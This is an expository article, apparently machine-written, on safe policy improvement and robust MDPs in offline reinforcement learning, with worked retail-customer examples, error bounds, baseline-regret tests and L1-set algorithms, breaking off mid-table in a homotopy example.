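# Robust Optimization and Baseline Regret in Safe Policy Improvement

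## Improving an existing policy from a fixed set of data

Safe policy improvement is a problem in reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with choosing actions whose consequences unfold over time. An organisation has a rule for some repeated decision and records of what happened under that rule. It cannot experiment, so it wants to compute a better rule from those records alone, with some assurance that the new rule will not do worse than the old one. Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees*, had companies, hospitals and investors in mind. An untested strategy can do real harm in these settings, so a manager will not usually adopt one without a guarantee of how it compares with the current strategy.

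Researchers call this setting offline, or batch, reinforcement learning. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke observed in *Deep SPI* (2025) that most guarantees for safe policy improvement hold only for problems small enough to list every state and action in a table. The definitions below assume such a table.

### The decision problem

Suppose a retailer decides each month whether and how to contact each of its customers. It sorts them into 25 states by how recently they bought and how much they spend, then picks one of four actions for each customer: do nothing, send a reminder, offer a discount, or telephone. The retailer makes some profit or loss on the customer that month, and by the next month the customer may be in a different state.

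The standard model for this is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states X, a set of actions A, a reward r(x,a) between −R_max and R_max for taking action a in state x, a probability P(x′|x,a) that the next state is x′, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include whatever matters in a customer's history.

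A policy π gives the probability π(a|x) of each action in each state. Its return, ρ(π,P), is the expected discounted sum of rewards that it earns when P governs the transitions. With γ = 0.95, a customer who yields a profit of 1 every month has a return of 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …, which comes to 20. The value function v(x) is the same sum for a process that starts in state x, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

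v(x) = Σ_a π(a|x) [ r(x,a) + γ Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) v(x′) ]

A Bellman update computes a better estimate of v by substituting the current estimate into the right-hand side. Each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates converge. The expression in square brackets is the action value, which is the value of taking a now and following π afterwards. To find the best policy instead of evaluating a given one, we replace the average over actions with a maximum. This maximum causes many of the problems described below.

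The occupancy distribution u_π(x) is the discounted share of time that the process spends in state x under policy π:

u_π(x) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(X_t = x)

The return equals the average reward under u_π, divided by 1−γ. A model error in a state affects a policy's return only to the extent that the policy visits that state, which u_π measures.

The baseline policy, π_B, is the one now in use. Write P* for the true transition probabilities, which nobody knows. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, call a policy π safe if ρ(π,P*) ≥ ρ(π_B,P*). With finite data one can rarely be certain of this, so most work asks for it with a stated probability and allows a small shortfall ζ:

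Pr( ρ(π,P*) ≥ ρ(π_B,P*) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

A positive ζ permits a policy slightly worse than the baseline. "Safe" here refers only to total return relative to π_B, so if the retailer's present strategy drives some customers to complain, a safe policy may do so too. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) therefore adds a separate restriction that rules out actions too likely to lead to states marked as unsafe.

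### Counting, and how far the counts can be wrong

Each row of the retailer's logs records a state, an action and the state that followed. Let N(x,a) be the number of rows with action a in state x, and N(x,a,x′) the number of those after which x′ came next. The estimated model uses the observed frequencies:

P̂(x′|x,a) = N(x,a,x′) / N(x,a)

Petrik and colleagues assume the rewards are known, but the extension to estimated rewards is simple. The weakness of P̂ is that it doesn't record how many observations each estimate is based on. For example, one success in two attempts and 500 in 1,000 both give a probability of one half.

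The error function e(x,a) restores that information by giving an upper bound on the L1 distance between the true and estimated next-state distributions, Σ_x′ |P*(x′|x,a) − P̂(x′|x,a)|. This distance is 0 when the distributions agree and 2 when they have no state in common. Half of it is the amount of probability that would have to move between states to turn the estimate into the true distribution.

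To get such a bound from the counts, Petrik and colleagues use an inequality that Weissman and colleagues published in 2003. For a single state-action pair with N independent samples, the probability that the L1 distance reaches ε is at most

(2^|X| − 2) · exp(−Nε²/2)

The exponential is the usual bound on how far an observed frequency is from its probability. The factor in front counts the groups of next states that the bound has to cover, since the L1 distance is twice the largest discrepancy over any group. These are all 2^|X| groups except the empty one and the full one, where no discrepancy is possible.

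The retailer needs the bound to hold for all 100 of its state-action pairs at once. A union bound takes care of this: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So one allows each pair a failure probability of δ/(|X||A|), and the total comes to at most δ. Solving for ε, and dropping the −2 for simplicity, gives

e(x,a) = √( (2/N(x,a)) · log( |X||A|2^|X| / δ ) )

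With 25 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 24.9. A state-action pair with 1,000 samples then has e ≈ 0.22. If reminders won back half of the customers in some state in the logged data, the true share lies between about 39% and 61%. With 100 samples, e is about 0.71, and the same estimate could be off by about 35 percentage points in either direction. Below about 13 samples, the formula gives more than 2, the maximum possible L1 distance, so the bound is uninformative.

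Most of the width comes from the number of states, since the term 2^|X| contributes 17.3 of the 24.9. With 1,000 samples, cutting δ tenfold to 0.005 widens e only from 0.22 to 0.23, whereas doubling the number of states to 50 widens it to 0.29. Allowing for moves to every state seems wasteful when a customer can only move to a few neighbouring states in a month. If every action led to at most four states, 2^4 could replace 2^25, and e would fall to 0.14.

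In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) show how to exploit this without knowing the number of successors. They rewrite each transition as a chain of yes-or-no steps (does the customer go to the first state? if not, to the second?). The number of samples required for a given guarantee then grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of linearly. This number is much smaller but still impractical. For 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, returns of size at most 1 and a permitted shortfall of 0.1 with 90% confidence, the method needs over 10 million samples per state-action pair.

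### The uncertainty set

The error function defines a set of models that the data have not ruled out. The uncertainty set Ξ contains every transition function ξ that satisfies

‖ξ(·|x,a) − P̂(·|x,a)‖₁ ≤ e(x,a) for all x and a

The set Ξ contains the true model P* with probability at least 1−δ. A policy that does at least as well as π_B in every model in Ξ is therefore safe with that same probability, so the statistical question becomes an optimization problem. The literature uses the term "nature" for an imagined opponent who picks the model from Ξ once the policy is known. The problem of finding the policy with the highest return against nature is a robust MDP.

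Ξ is (s,a)-rectangular, where s is the state and a is the action, so nature's choice at one state-action pair does not limit its choice at another. In an s-rectangular set, the choices are independent only between states, so nature might, for instance, have to share one error budget among the four actions in a state. Rectangularity makes maximizing worst-case return computationally manageable, because one can look for the worst case one pair (or one state) at a time inside each Bellman update.

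It also makes the set larger than necessary. Ξ includes models in which all 100 of the retailer's estimates are wrong by their full allowance, each in the most damaging direction, and models in which telephoning works in one state and fails in the next, even if the retailer knows that both depend on the same call centre. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) give the example of a robot component that fails with the same probability in several configurations. When state-action pairs are known to share a distribution, they pool the samples from those pairs. Pooling, together with two techniques for discarding actions that no optimal policy would take, reduced the data needed for safe policy improvement by orders of magnitude in their experiments.

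### Why the best policy for the estimated model is unsafe

Suppose the retailer treats P̂ as the truth and computes the best policy for it, π_sim. Petrik and colleagues bound the resulting loss in performance in two steps.

First fix any policy π and ask how much its return differs between P̂ and P*. No state has a value larger in size than R_max/(1−γ), so in any one month the error in the model shifts the expected value of the next state by at most e(x,a)·R_max/(1−γ). Discounting these shifts and adding them up over all future months gives

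|ρ(π,P̂) − ρ(π,P*)| ≤ γR_max/(1−γ)² · Σ_x u_π(x) e_π(x)

where e_π(x) is the error for the actions that π takes in x, and u_π is its occupancy distribution in the true MDP.

Now compare π_sim with the truly optimal policy π*. The estimated model may understate the return of π* by one such gap and overstate the return of π_sim by another. Since π_sim is at least as good as π* in the estimated model, its true return can fall short of the optimum by at most the two gaps together. Nobody knows in advance which states either policy will visit, so the last step replaces both averages by the largest error anywhere in the table, ‖e‖_∞:

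ρ(π*,P*) − ρ(π_sim,P*) ≤ 2γR_max‖e‖_∞ / (1−γ)²

With γ = 0.95 and R_max = 1, the factor multiplying ‖e‖_∞ is 760. If every pair had 1,000 samples, the bound would be about 170, but returns in this problem lie between −20 and 20, so no policy could lose more than 40. The bound drops below 40 only when every pair has about 18,000 samples, and reaches 1 only when every pair has about 29 million. The bound depends on the largest error, so a single action that the baseline never tries in some state makes it useless. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, note that ‖e‖_∞ would be 2 in all of their experiments.

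Even a small bound would not establish that π_sim is safe, because the bound limits how far π_sim can be from the optimum, and the baseline may already be closer.

Solving the estimated model can hurt the retailer even outside the worst case. Suppose the retailer almost always sends a reminder to customers in a lapsed state. Reminders win back half of them, and the logs hold 1,000 cases. A telephone call wins back only a fifth, but the logs hold a single call. If a customer won back is worth 10, a lost one is worth 0, and the two actions cost the same, the true values are 5 for the reminder and 2 for the call. With probability 0.2, the one recorded call succeeded. P̂ then predicts that calls always succeed, so π_sim telephones everyone in this state, and the retailer earns 2 per customer instead of the 5 it earns from reminders. With probability 0.8, the call failed and π_sim keeps the reminder.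 In this state, the retailer can therefore lose by solving the estimated model but cannot gain. If ten states each have one such action, the chance of at least one lucky sample is 89%.

The maximum in the Bellman update tends to select these flukes, because an action with few samples is more likely than others to look far better than it is. Every state from which customers drift into the lapsed state then inherits part of the inflated value, and the policy may start steering customers towards the lapsed state. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes the same mechanism in offline reinforcement learning generally, where value estimates for weakly represented actions rely on extrapolation and Bellman updates pass the error on.

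Laroche and colleagues observed this failure on a five-by-five grid with four actions, where the agent moved in the chosen direction 75% of the time and slipped otherwise. The baseline had a return of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. They drew 100,000 data sets and solved the model estimated from each. On average the result beat the baseline, but the worst 1% of runs were very poor, sometimes even with large data sets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that even large logs contained state-action pairs seen only once or twice. When they collected the data with a policy that chose uniformly among the actions, the same method became safe at 100 trajectories. This supports the explanation that safety depends on how the data are spread over the pairs, and that the logs of a settled strategy cover them poorly.

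### Baseline bootstrapping

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), the method of Laroche and colleagues, forbids changes where data are scarce. The user sets a threshold N∧, and for every state-action pair with fewer samples than that, the new policy must copy the baseline's probability exactly. In each state, the remaining probability goes to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value. Suppose four actions have estimated values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and baseline probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the first and last are poorly sampled. The new policy keeps 0.1 and 0.2 for those two and puts the other 0.7 on the third action, even though the fourth looks better. The single lucky telephone call therefore cannot make the policy worse. If the company cannot write down its present strategy, it can estimate π_B from the logs, as in *Safe Policy Improvement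 with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019). With probability 1−δ, the new policy provably falls short of the baseline by at most some ζ, but this bound is too loose to be of much use at practical thresholds. In experiments on the 25-state grid, N∧ = 20 worked well, but with δ = 0.05 the error term in ζ at that threshold is about 128, while no return on the grid exceeds 1. Practitioners therefore set N∧ by hand, as Engelen and colleagues note.

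The threshold also separates pairs whose errors hardly differ, since a pair just below it counts as unknown and a pair just above it as known. A later variant, Soft-SPIBB, lets the policy depart from the baseline by an amount that depends on e(x,a), but *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) shows that it is not provably safe, contrary to its inventors' claim. The alternatives to bootstrapping also use the size of the error. They evaluate policies under the worst model in Ξ, subtract a penalty from the rewards of poorly sampled pairs, or carry the estimation error through the Bellman updates.

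## Why maximizing worst-case return can fail to beat the baseline

The solution of a robust MDP is the policy with the highest worst-case return over the uncertainty set:

max_π min_{ξ∈Ξ} ρ(π,ξ)

Call a policy's worst-case return its floor. The max-min policy, π_0, is the one with the highest floor.

The literature usually traces this objective to two 2005 papers, Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming*, which began as a 2002 technical report, and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. In both, the goal is to protect a policy against errors in the estimated transition probabilities. Satia and Lave had considered uncertain transitions in 1973, but according to Iyengar the early formulations took at least ten times as much computation as an ordinary MDP. The 2005 papers showed that little extra computation is needed for suitable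 uncertainty sets built from statistical confidence regions. In Nilim and El Ghaoui's path-planning example, the robust strategy had a much better worst-case travel time than the classical one, even with only a crude guess at the level of uncertainty. The objective is still standard, and *RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark library for robust reinforcement learning, uses it to define the classical robust MDP.

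There is no baseline in this objective. If Ξ contains the true model, the max-min policy satisfies

ρ(π_0,P*) ≥ min_ξ ρ(π_0,ξ) ≥ min_ξ ρ(π_B,ξ)

The first inequality holds because P* is in the uncertainty set, and the second because no policy has a higher worst-case return than π_0. So π_0's true return is at least the baseline's worst-case return. To be safe, π_0 would have to match or exceed the baseline's true return, which is usually higher.

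### A higher floor with a lower return

Suppose the baseline's action returns between 0 and 10 depending on the model, and 5 in the true model, while an alternative returns 1 in every model. Max-min picks the alternative because its worst-case return is 1 rather than 0, so the true return drops from 5 to 1. This happens even though the uncertainty set Ξ contains the true model and the new policy achieves its guaranteed return.

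The outcome depends on the width of the baseline's range. If more data narrowed that range to between 2 and 8, max-min would keep the baseline. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly states that, in offline reinforcement learning, maximizing worst-case return improves on the data-collecting policy only for certain settings of the algorithm's parameters.

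The inequalities above also limit the damage. The max-min policy can fall short of the baseline by no more than the distance between the baseline's true return and its floor. For any policy π, Chow and colleagues bound this distance by

2γR_max/(1−γ)² · Σ_x u_π(x) e_π(x)

This is twice the earlier bound on the gap between P̂ and P*, because P* and nature's choice can lie on opposite sides of P̂. Accurate data on the baseline's actions therefore protect against a large loss, and logs that the baseline generated usually contain more data on those actions than on any others.

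The risk is greater when the logs come from a policy other than the baseline. In *ARMOR*, Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2022) warn that the policy with the best worst case may not beat the baseline once deployed if the data do not cover everything the baseline does. A later paper by the same group, *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023), gives an example with five cells in a row. The agent starts in the middle, the leftmost cell gives a reward of 0.1 and the rightmost gives 1. The baseline always goes right, but the logs come from a policy that always went left. Since the data contain nothing about going right, a typical offline method goes left and gets 0.1.

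Robust MDPs may fail to beat the baseline even when the baseline itself collected the data. On the five-by-five grid described earlier, Laroche and colleagues found that robust MDPs did worse on average than solving the estimated model. The robust policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where the data were densest, and did not head for the goal. A likely reason is that the robust MDPs' uncertainty set also allows each reward to be wrong by up to e(x,a)·R_max. In the worst case, every step then carries a penalty, which is smallest where there are many samples. The worst 1% of runs did too poorly to appear on the plot, and the same was true when the data came from a policy that chose its actions uniformly. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) also reports poor results for robust MDPs, in a benchmark of randomly generated MDPs with a strong baseline, but does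 not discuss them further.

Ties in worst-case return cause a related problem. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with two states, only one of which pays a reward. From the unrewarded state, action a₁ leads to the rewarded one with probability ξ and action a₂ with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. At ξ = 0 neither action succeeds, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0 and is max-min optimal. Yet a₂ is better at every other value of ξ. With γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.5, a₂ returns 6.2 and a₁ returns 4.5. If the baseline takes a₂, solving the robust MDP could produce a policy that takes a₁ instead and does worse than the baseline whenever ξ > 0.

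Abate and colleagues therefore choose a max-min optimal policy that no other policy dominates, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every model and better in some. Such a policy always exists, and finding it adds little computation. This does not help in the example with payoffs from 0 to 10, because the alternative with a payoff of 1 is the only max-min optimal policy, and the baseline does not dominate it, since the baseline's payoff might be 0.

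### Testing the new policy before adopting it

A company can avoid these losses by checking π_0 before using it. In the procedure that Petrik and colleagues analyse, it adopts π_0 only if

min_ξ ρ(π_0,ξ) > max_ξ ρ(π_B,ξ)

and otherwise keeps the baseline. The new policy's worst case has to exceed the baseline's best case. If the test passes and Ξ contains P*, then

ρ(π_0,P*) ≥ min_ξ ρ(π_0,ξ) > max_ξ ρ(π_B,ξ) ≥ ρ(π_B,P*)

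so π_0 is safe. If the test fails, the company keeps what it has, which is safe by definition. It does not matter that the company chose π_0 using the same data, because whether Ξ contains P* has nothing to do with the policy. In the example above, the test compares 1 with 10, rejects the alternative and preserves the return of 5.

The test is so strict that the baseline can fail it when compared with itself. In the example, putting π_B on both sides requires 0 to exceed 10. This happens because the test evaluates the candidate under its least favourable model and the baseline under its most favourable one, although only one model can be true.

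Suppose a policy earns exactly c more than the baseline in every model. Its floor is the baseline's floor plus c, so it passes only if c is larger than the whole width of the baseline's range:

c > max_ξ ρ(π_B,ξ) − min_ξ ρ(π_B,ξ)

This width can be large. Suppose a retailer's customer yields a profit of 1 in a month when active and nothing otherwise, and the estimated probability of being active under the baseline is 0.5 each month, whatever happened the month before. With γ = 0.95, the estimated return from next month onwards is 9.5. With 1,000 samples per state-action pair, the true probability could be between 0.39 and 0.61, as in the earlier example of reminders, and the return between 7.4 and 11.6. The test would reject a policy that improved the return by 4 per customer in every model. The retailer would need about 18,000 samples of every state-action pair that the baseline uses before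 the test could accept an improvement of 1.

Petrik and colleagues construct a small example in which the test blocks the best policy. In the starting state, the baseline takes an action with reward 0, and the optimal policy takes one with reward 1. Both actions lead to the same second state, where the two policies behave identically. The model of the starting state is exact, but the second state's reward is unknown. It is either +10/γ or −10/γ, which adds 10 or −10 to the return after discounting.

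| | Second state yields a gain | Second state yields a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the optimal policy | 11 | −9 |
| Return of the baseline | 10 | −10 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

Max-min selects the right policy here, since its worst-case return is −9 and the baseline's is −10. The test then compares −9 with the baseline's return of +10 in the other model and rejects the policy, although it is better than the baseline by 1 in both models. The regret objective takes the difference within each model before finding the worst case, which gives a guaranteed improvement of 1.

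With other numbers, the loss can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the optimal policy gains c in the starting state, and the second state adds either K or −K to both its return and the baseline's. The test then compares c − K with K and rejects the policy whenever K is at least c/2. For example, it rejects an improvement of 1,000 if K is 500 or more.

### When the baseline's return is known

Chow and colleagues had proposed a less demanding test a year earlier. They assumed that the company knows the baseline's true return, and adopted π_0 if

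min_ξ ρ(π_0,ξ) > ρ(π_B,P*)

The baseline's true return cannot exceed its best case, so this test accepts every policy that the 2016 test accepts, and sometimes others. If the retailer in the example above knows that the baseline returns 9.5, an improvement only has to exceed 2.1 instead of 4.2.

The assumption is reasonable when the baseline has produced a large set of logs, because the retailer can average the logged returns without modeling the transitions. If returns lie between −20 and 20 and the logs cover 10,000 independent customers, then by Hoeffding's inequality the true return is at most about 0.5 above the observed average, with 95% confidence. Each customer's record must be long enough that discounting makes later profits negligible. Any remaining error carries over into the guarantee, so if the retailer's estimate is 0.5 too low, it may accept a policy almost 0.5 worse than the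 baseline.

Laroche and colleagues find it more natural to assume that the company knows the baseline policy than the policy's return, since the aim is to improve an existing policy. They mention policies trained in a simulator and then run in the real environment, and dialogue systems that experts designed by hand. In such cases the company may have no record of real returns when it first wants an improvement. The 2016 test needs only the policy and the uncertainty set.

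The two versions also differ in how far the result can fall below the true optimum. With a known baseline return, Chow and colleagues bound the loss by

2γR_max/(1−γ)² · Σ_x u_π*(x) e_π*(x)

This bound contains the average error along the path of the optimal policy π*, rather than the largest error anywhere in the table, as the bound for solving the estimated model did. An untried action therefore loosens the bound only if π* uses it. In the 2016 version, Petrik and colleagues add a second term of the same form for the baseline, whose return is now uncertain too. In both versions, the loss is never greater than the baseline's.

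In the two-state example, the optimal policy can be rejected even when the baseline's return is known. Chow and colleagues use the same example and take the gain of 10 as the true outcome. The baseline's known return is then 10, which is higher than the optimal policy's worst-case return of −9. If the second state had yielded a loss, the baseline's known return would have been −10 and the policy would have been accepted.

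A company that knows its baseline returned 10 could rule out the model with the loss, and the optimal policy would then be an obvious improvement. The test doesn't use this knowledge, because nature still chooses from all of Ξ. One could restrict Ξ to models consistent with the known return, but that return depends on the transitions in many states at once, so the set would no longer be rectangular.

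### All or nothing

Both tests accept or reject a policy as a whole. Chow and colleagues give the example of an MDP made up of two separate MDPs, one modeled very well and the other poorly. The process starts in either one with equal probability and stays there. The sensible solution is to use the optimized policy where the model is good and the baseline where it is poor, but the test returns the baseline for both.

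Suppose the retailer has as many customers in a new foreign market as it has at home. At home, the baseline returns between 4.9 and 5.1, and an optimized policy returns between 6.9 and 7.1. Abroad, the baseline returns between 0 and 10, with a true value of 5, and a cautious alternative returns 1 in every model. Max-min combines the optimized policy at home with the cautious one abroad, for a worst-case return of (6.9 + 1)/2 = 3.95. This is below the baseline's true return of 5, so the retailer keeps the baseline in both markets.

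The sensible combination would return about 6. Proposing it instead of the max-min policy would not help, because its worst-case return is only (6.9 + 0)/2 = 3.45. Yet it beats the baseline by at least (6.9 − 5.1)/2 = 0.9 in every model, because the two policies act identically abroad.

Here the retailer could test each market separately. Most problems cannot be split this way, because customers move between well-sampled and poorly sampled states, and changing the action in one state changes how often they reach the others.

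In practice, the tests may reject every new policy. In the experiments of Laroche and colleagues, the robust MDP policies never passed the safety test, so a company following the full procedure would never have changed its policy. The poor results on the grid come from using the robust policies without the test.

### Choosing among the policies that pass

Max-min has a further drawback even when the test accepts its policy. Suppose the baseline's return is known to be 5, and there are three candidates:

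| Policy | Return in the estimated model | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5.5 |
| B | 9 | 5.2 |
| C | 10 | 4 |

Max-min chooses A. Policy B is also certain to beat the baseline and looks much better in the estimated model, so most companies would prefer it. Chow and colleagues therefore propose maximizing the return in the estimated model while requiring the true return to be at least the baseline's. The true return is unknown, so they replace it with the worst case over Ξ.

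They handle the constraint with a Lagrangian, which turns it into a penalty or bonus with an adjustable weight λ ≥ 0. Writing b for the baseline's known return, each policy gets the score

ρ(π,P̂) + λ · ( min_ξ ρ(π,ξ) − b )

At λ = 0, policy C has the highest score, but its floor is 1 below the baseline's return. The algorithm raises λ when the current best policy's floor is below b and lowers λ when the floor is above b. Policy C scores 10 − λ and policy B scores 9 + 0.2λ, so B scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.83.

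The score combines returns from two models, but ordinary solvers handle one process at a time. Chow and colleagues therefore combine the two processes into an augmented robust MDP. Its state is a pair (x,y), where x moves according to nature's model and y according to P̂. Both parts receive the same action a, and the reward is λr(x,a) + r(y,a). The augmented MDP has |X|² states, so the retailer's 25 states become 625. The algorithm has to solve it again every time λ changes.

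The policy chooses its action from both x and y, so for every real customer the retailer would have to run a simulated one at run time that receives the same actions and moves according to P̂. The two customers' states soon differ. The real customer may still be buying when the simulated one has lapsed, and a single action then has to serve both. The objective counts the simulated customer's profit, which the retailer never receives. The real customer's profit enters only through the constraint, so earning more than b from real customers does not improve the objective. The preference for B over A that motivated the method therefore need not carry over to the policy it computes.

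Step (b) of the published safety argument also contains an error. It states that the optimal worst-case value over Ξ is greater than or equal to the value under P*. The sign should be ≤, because P* belongs to Ξ and the minimum over Ξ cannot exceed the value at P*. The surrounding text supports this correction by describing the worst-case value as a lower bound. Even with the correct sign, the step shows only that a safe policy exists, which is already known because the baseline is safe.

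More directly, any policy with a floor of at least b has a true return of at least b. The company should check the final policy's floor, because a policy can have the best score at the final λ without having a floor of at least b. In the example, λ settles at 0.83, where B and C both score about 9.17, so a solver could return C.

The augmented method's constraint implies that, apart from exact ties, the method cannot find a safe policy when the simpler test returns the baseline, although Chow and colleagues state that it can. A policy can have a floor of at least b only if the highest floor, that of π_0, is at least b, which is almost exactly the condition in the simpler test. The simulated state cannot raise the highest floor, because it contains no information about the real customer's next move, and Iyengar proved that even a policy that uses the entire history has no higher floor than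 the best one that uses only the current state. In the two-state example, the highest floor is −9 and the baseline's return is 10, so the augmented method also returns the baseline.

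## Algorithms for solving rectangular robust MDPs

A company has to compute the max-min policy before it can test or use it. For a rectangular uncertainty set, a modified Bellman update does this. It replaces the estimated next-state distribution with the least favourable one in the set:

v(x) = max_a [ r(x,a) + γ · min_p Σ_x′ p(x′) v(x′) ]

The minimum is over all distributions p within L1 distance e(x,a) of P̂(·|x,a). Robust value iteration starts from any initial estimate of v and repeats this robust Bellman update until the values converge.

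### Why the updates converge, and what they cost

Suppose two guesses at v differ by at most d in every state. For a fixed action and a fixed p, the two averages also differ by at most d, and discounting reduces this to γd. Taking the minimum over p and then the maximum over actions cannot widen the gap. Each update therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as in an ordinary MDP, so the values converge to a unique solution. With γ = 0.95 and returns between −20 and 20, 149 updates starting from zero bring every value to within 0.01 of that solution. With γ = 0.995 and returns of up to 200, the same accuracy takes almost 2,000 updates.

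This argument does not use rectangularity, but the meaning of v depends on it. The update finds the worst distribution for each state-action pair separately. If Ξ is rectangular, these distributions together form a model in Ξ, and v is the highest worst-case value that any policy can achieve. Otherwise, the combined model may lie outside Ξ, in which case v is only a lower bound on that value. Finding the best policy for a general Ξ is NP-hard.

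Most of the computing time goes into the inner minimum. For one state-action pair, an ordinary update computes a weighted average of n numbers, where n is the number of states. The robust update has to solve a linear program, which is an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2020) gives the worst-case running time of general-purpose algorithms for this program as about n^4.5. The retailer with 100 state-action pairs would have to solve about 15,000 such programs. This approach is manageable with 25 states, but not with 1,000 states and hundreds of actions.

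### Solving the L1 case by sorting

The L1 problem has a simple solution. Suppose an action leads to three states with estimated probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and values 10, 4 and 0. The estimated average value is 6.2. If the budget e is 0.4, nature can move 0.2 of probability, since the L1 distance counts both the decrease in one state and the increase in another. Nature lowers the average most by moving this probability from the best state to the worst. The probabilities become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the average falls to 4.2.

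With a larger budget, nature moves all the probability out of the best state and then starts on the next best. At e = 1.2, it moves 0.5 from the first state and 0.1 from the second, and the average falls to 0.8. The algorithm therefore sorts the states by value and moves probability from the best remaining state to the worst until the budget runs out or the worst state has all the probability.

Sorting takes on the order of n log n steps. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, as in the retailer's model, the sorted order is the same for every state-action pair. The algorithm then needs to sort only once per update, and the remaining work for each pair is proportional to n, as in an ordinary MDP.

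The solution also shows how pessimistic the set is. With 1,000 samples and e ≈ 0.22, nature can send 11% of the retailer's customers to the least profitable of the 25 states, even if the action has never led a customer there from the current state. In their experiments, Ho and colleagues prevent this by allowing only next states with positive probability in the estimated model. The set is then guaranteed to contain the true model only if the data include every possible next state.

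### Choosing weights from the value function

The L1 distance weights errors in every state's probability equally, although some errors affect the expected value much more than others. If five next states have values 0, 0, 0, 0 and −5, only the probability of the fifth affects the expected value. With 100 samples spread evenly over the five states, the total L1 error stays below about 0.26 in 95% of cases, so nature may move about 0.13 of probability into the fifth state. The estimated probability of that state alone is usually within 0.08 of the true value. The unweighted set is wider than necessary because it also allows for harmless errors among the first four states.

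A weighted L1 set corrects for this by limiting

Σ_x′ w(x′) |p(x′) − P̂(x′|x,a)| ≤ ψ

where a large weight w(x′) makes errors at x′ use up the budget ψ faster. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, derive the weights from an estimate z of the next states' values. The changes in probability sum to zero, so subtracting a constant λ from every value does not affect how much the average falls. A unit of budget spent at x′ can then lower the average by at most |z(x′) − λ|/w(x′), which gives

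worst-case average ≥ estimated average − ψ · max_x′ |z(x′) − λ| / w(x′)

In the unweighted case, the best λ is halfway between the highest and lowest values. For the three-state example, the bound is 6.2 − 0.4·5 = 4.2, which is exact. The bound is highest when the weights equalize the ratios, so w(x′) is proportional to |z(x′) − λ|. Russel and colleagues scale the weights so that their squares sum to one. In the five-state example with λ = 0, almost all the weight falls on the bad state.

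Changing the weights changes how likely the set is to contain the true transition distribution, so ψ has to be recomputed. The Bayesian version draws many transition distributions from the posterior, the probability distribution over models given the data. It measures each one's weighted distance from their mean and sets ψ so that only the permitted share lies farther away. Russel and colleagues tried this on RiverSwim, a standard test problem in which a swimmer can drift downstream for a small reward or swim upstream for a large one. At 95% confidence, the weights raised the guaranteed return from 2,278 to 21,591. These figures are guarantees, so the policy's return in the true model may have changed much less.

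The frequentist version is less convincing. It sorts the weights from largest to smallest and uses the bound

Pr( weighted distance ≥ ψ ) ≤ 2 Σ_{i=1}^{n−1} 2^{n−i} exp( −ψ²N / (2w_i²) )

The first term alone is 2^n · exp(−ψ²N/(2w_1²)). To keep it below the permitted failure probability, ψ must be at least w_1·e(x,a), where e is the unweighted error function. Any distribution within L1 distance e of the estimate is also within weighted distance w_1·e, so the weighted set contains the unweighted set and cannot give a better guarantee. In the RiverSwim table, weighting raises the frequentist L1 guarantee from 490 to 655, but this bound cannot explain the increase at equal confidence. The bound also assumes that the weights were fixed before the data were seen, whereas the value function normally comes from the same data. The Bayesian version does not have this problem, because the posterior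 is conditioned on the data.

### The homotopy method for weighted sets

With unequal weights, sorting by value no longer works, because the most damaging move may also use up a lot of the budget. Ho and colleagues solve the problem with a homotopy method, first published at a conference in 2018. A homotopy method starts from an easy version of a problem and follows the solution as the problem gradually changes into the one to be solved. Here the algorithm starts with a budget of zero, where nature must use P̂, and tracks the worst distribution as the budget increases.

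At any moment only two probabilities change, as one state (the donor) gives probability to another (the receiver). Moving one unit from donor j to receiver i normally costs w_i + w_j of budget and lowers the average by z_j − z_i. The fall per unit of budget is

(z_j − z_i) / (w_i + w_j)

In a second kind of move, nature moves to i some of the probability it gave to j earlier. This increases the weighted deviation by only w_i − w_j per unit of probability moved, because the deviation at j shrinks while the one at i grows.

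For each pair of states, the algorithm computes how much moving probability from the first state to the second lowers the average per unit of budget. It sorts the pairs from the steepest fall to the flattest and goes through the list once. It skips a pair if the first state has no probability left, and otherwise moves probability until none is left. One pass is enough because the worst-case average is a convex function of the budget, so its rate of fall never increases as the budget grows.

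One of the paper's examples has four next states with values 2.9, 0.9, 1.5 and 0, estimated probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and weights 1, 1, 2 and 2. The average value under the estimated probabilities is 1.3.

| Move | Probability moved | Budget per unit moved | Fall in average per unit of budget | Total budget used | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
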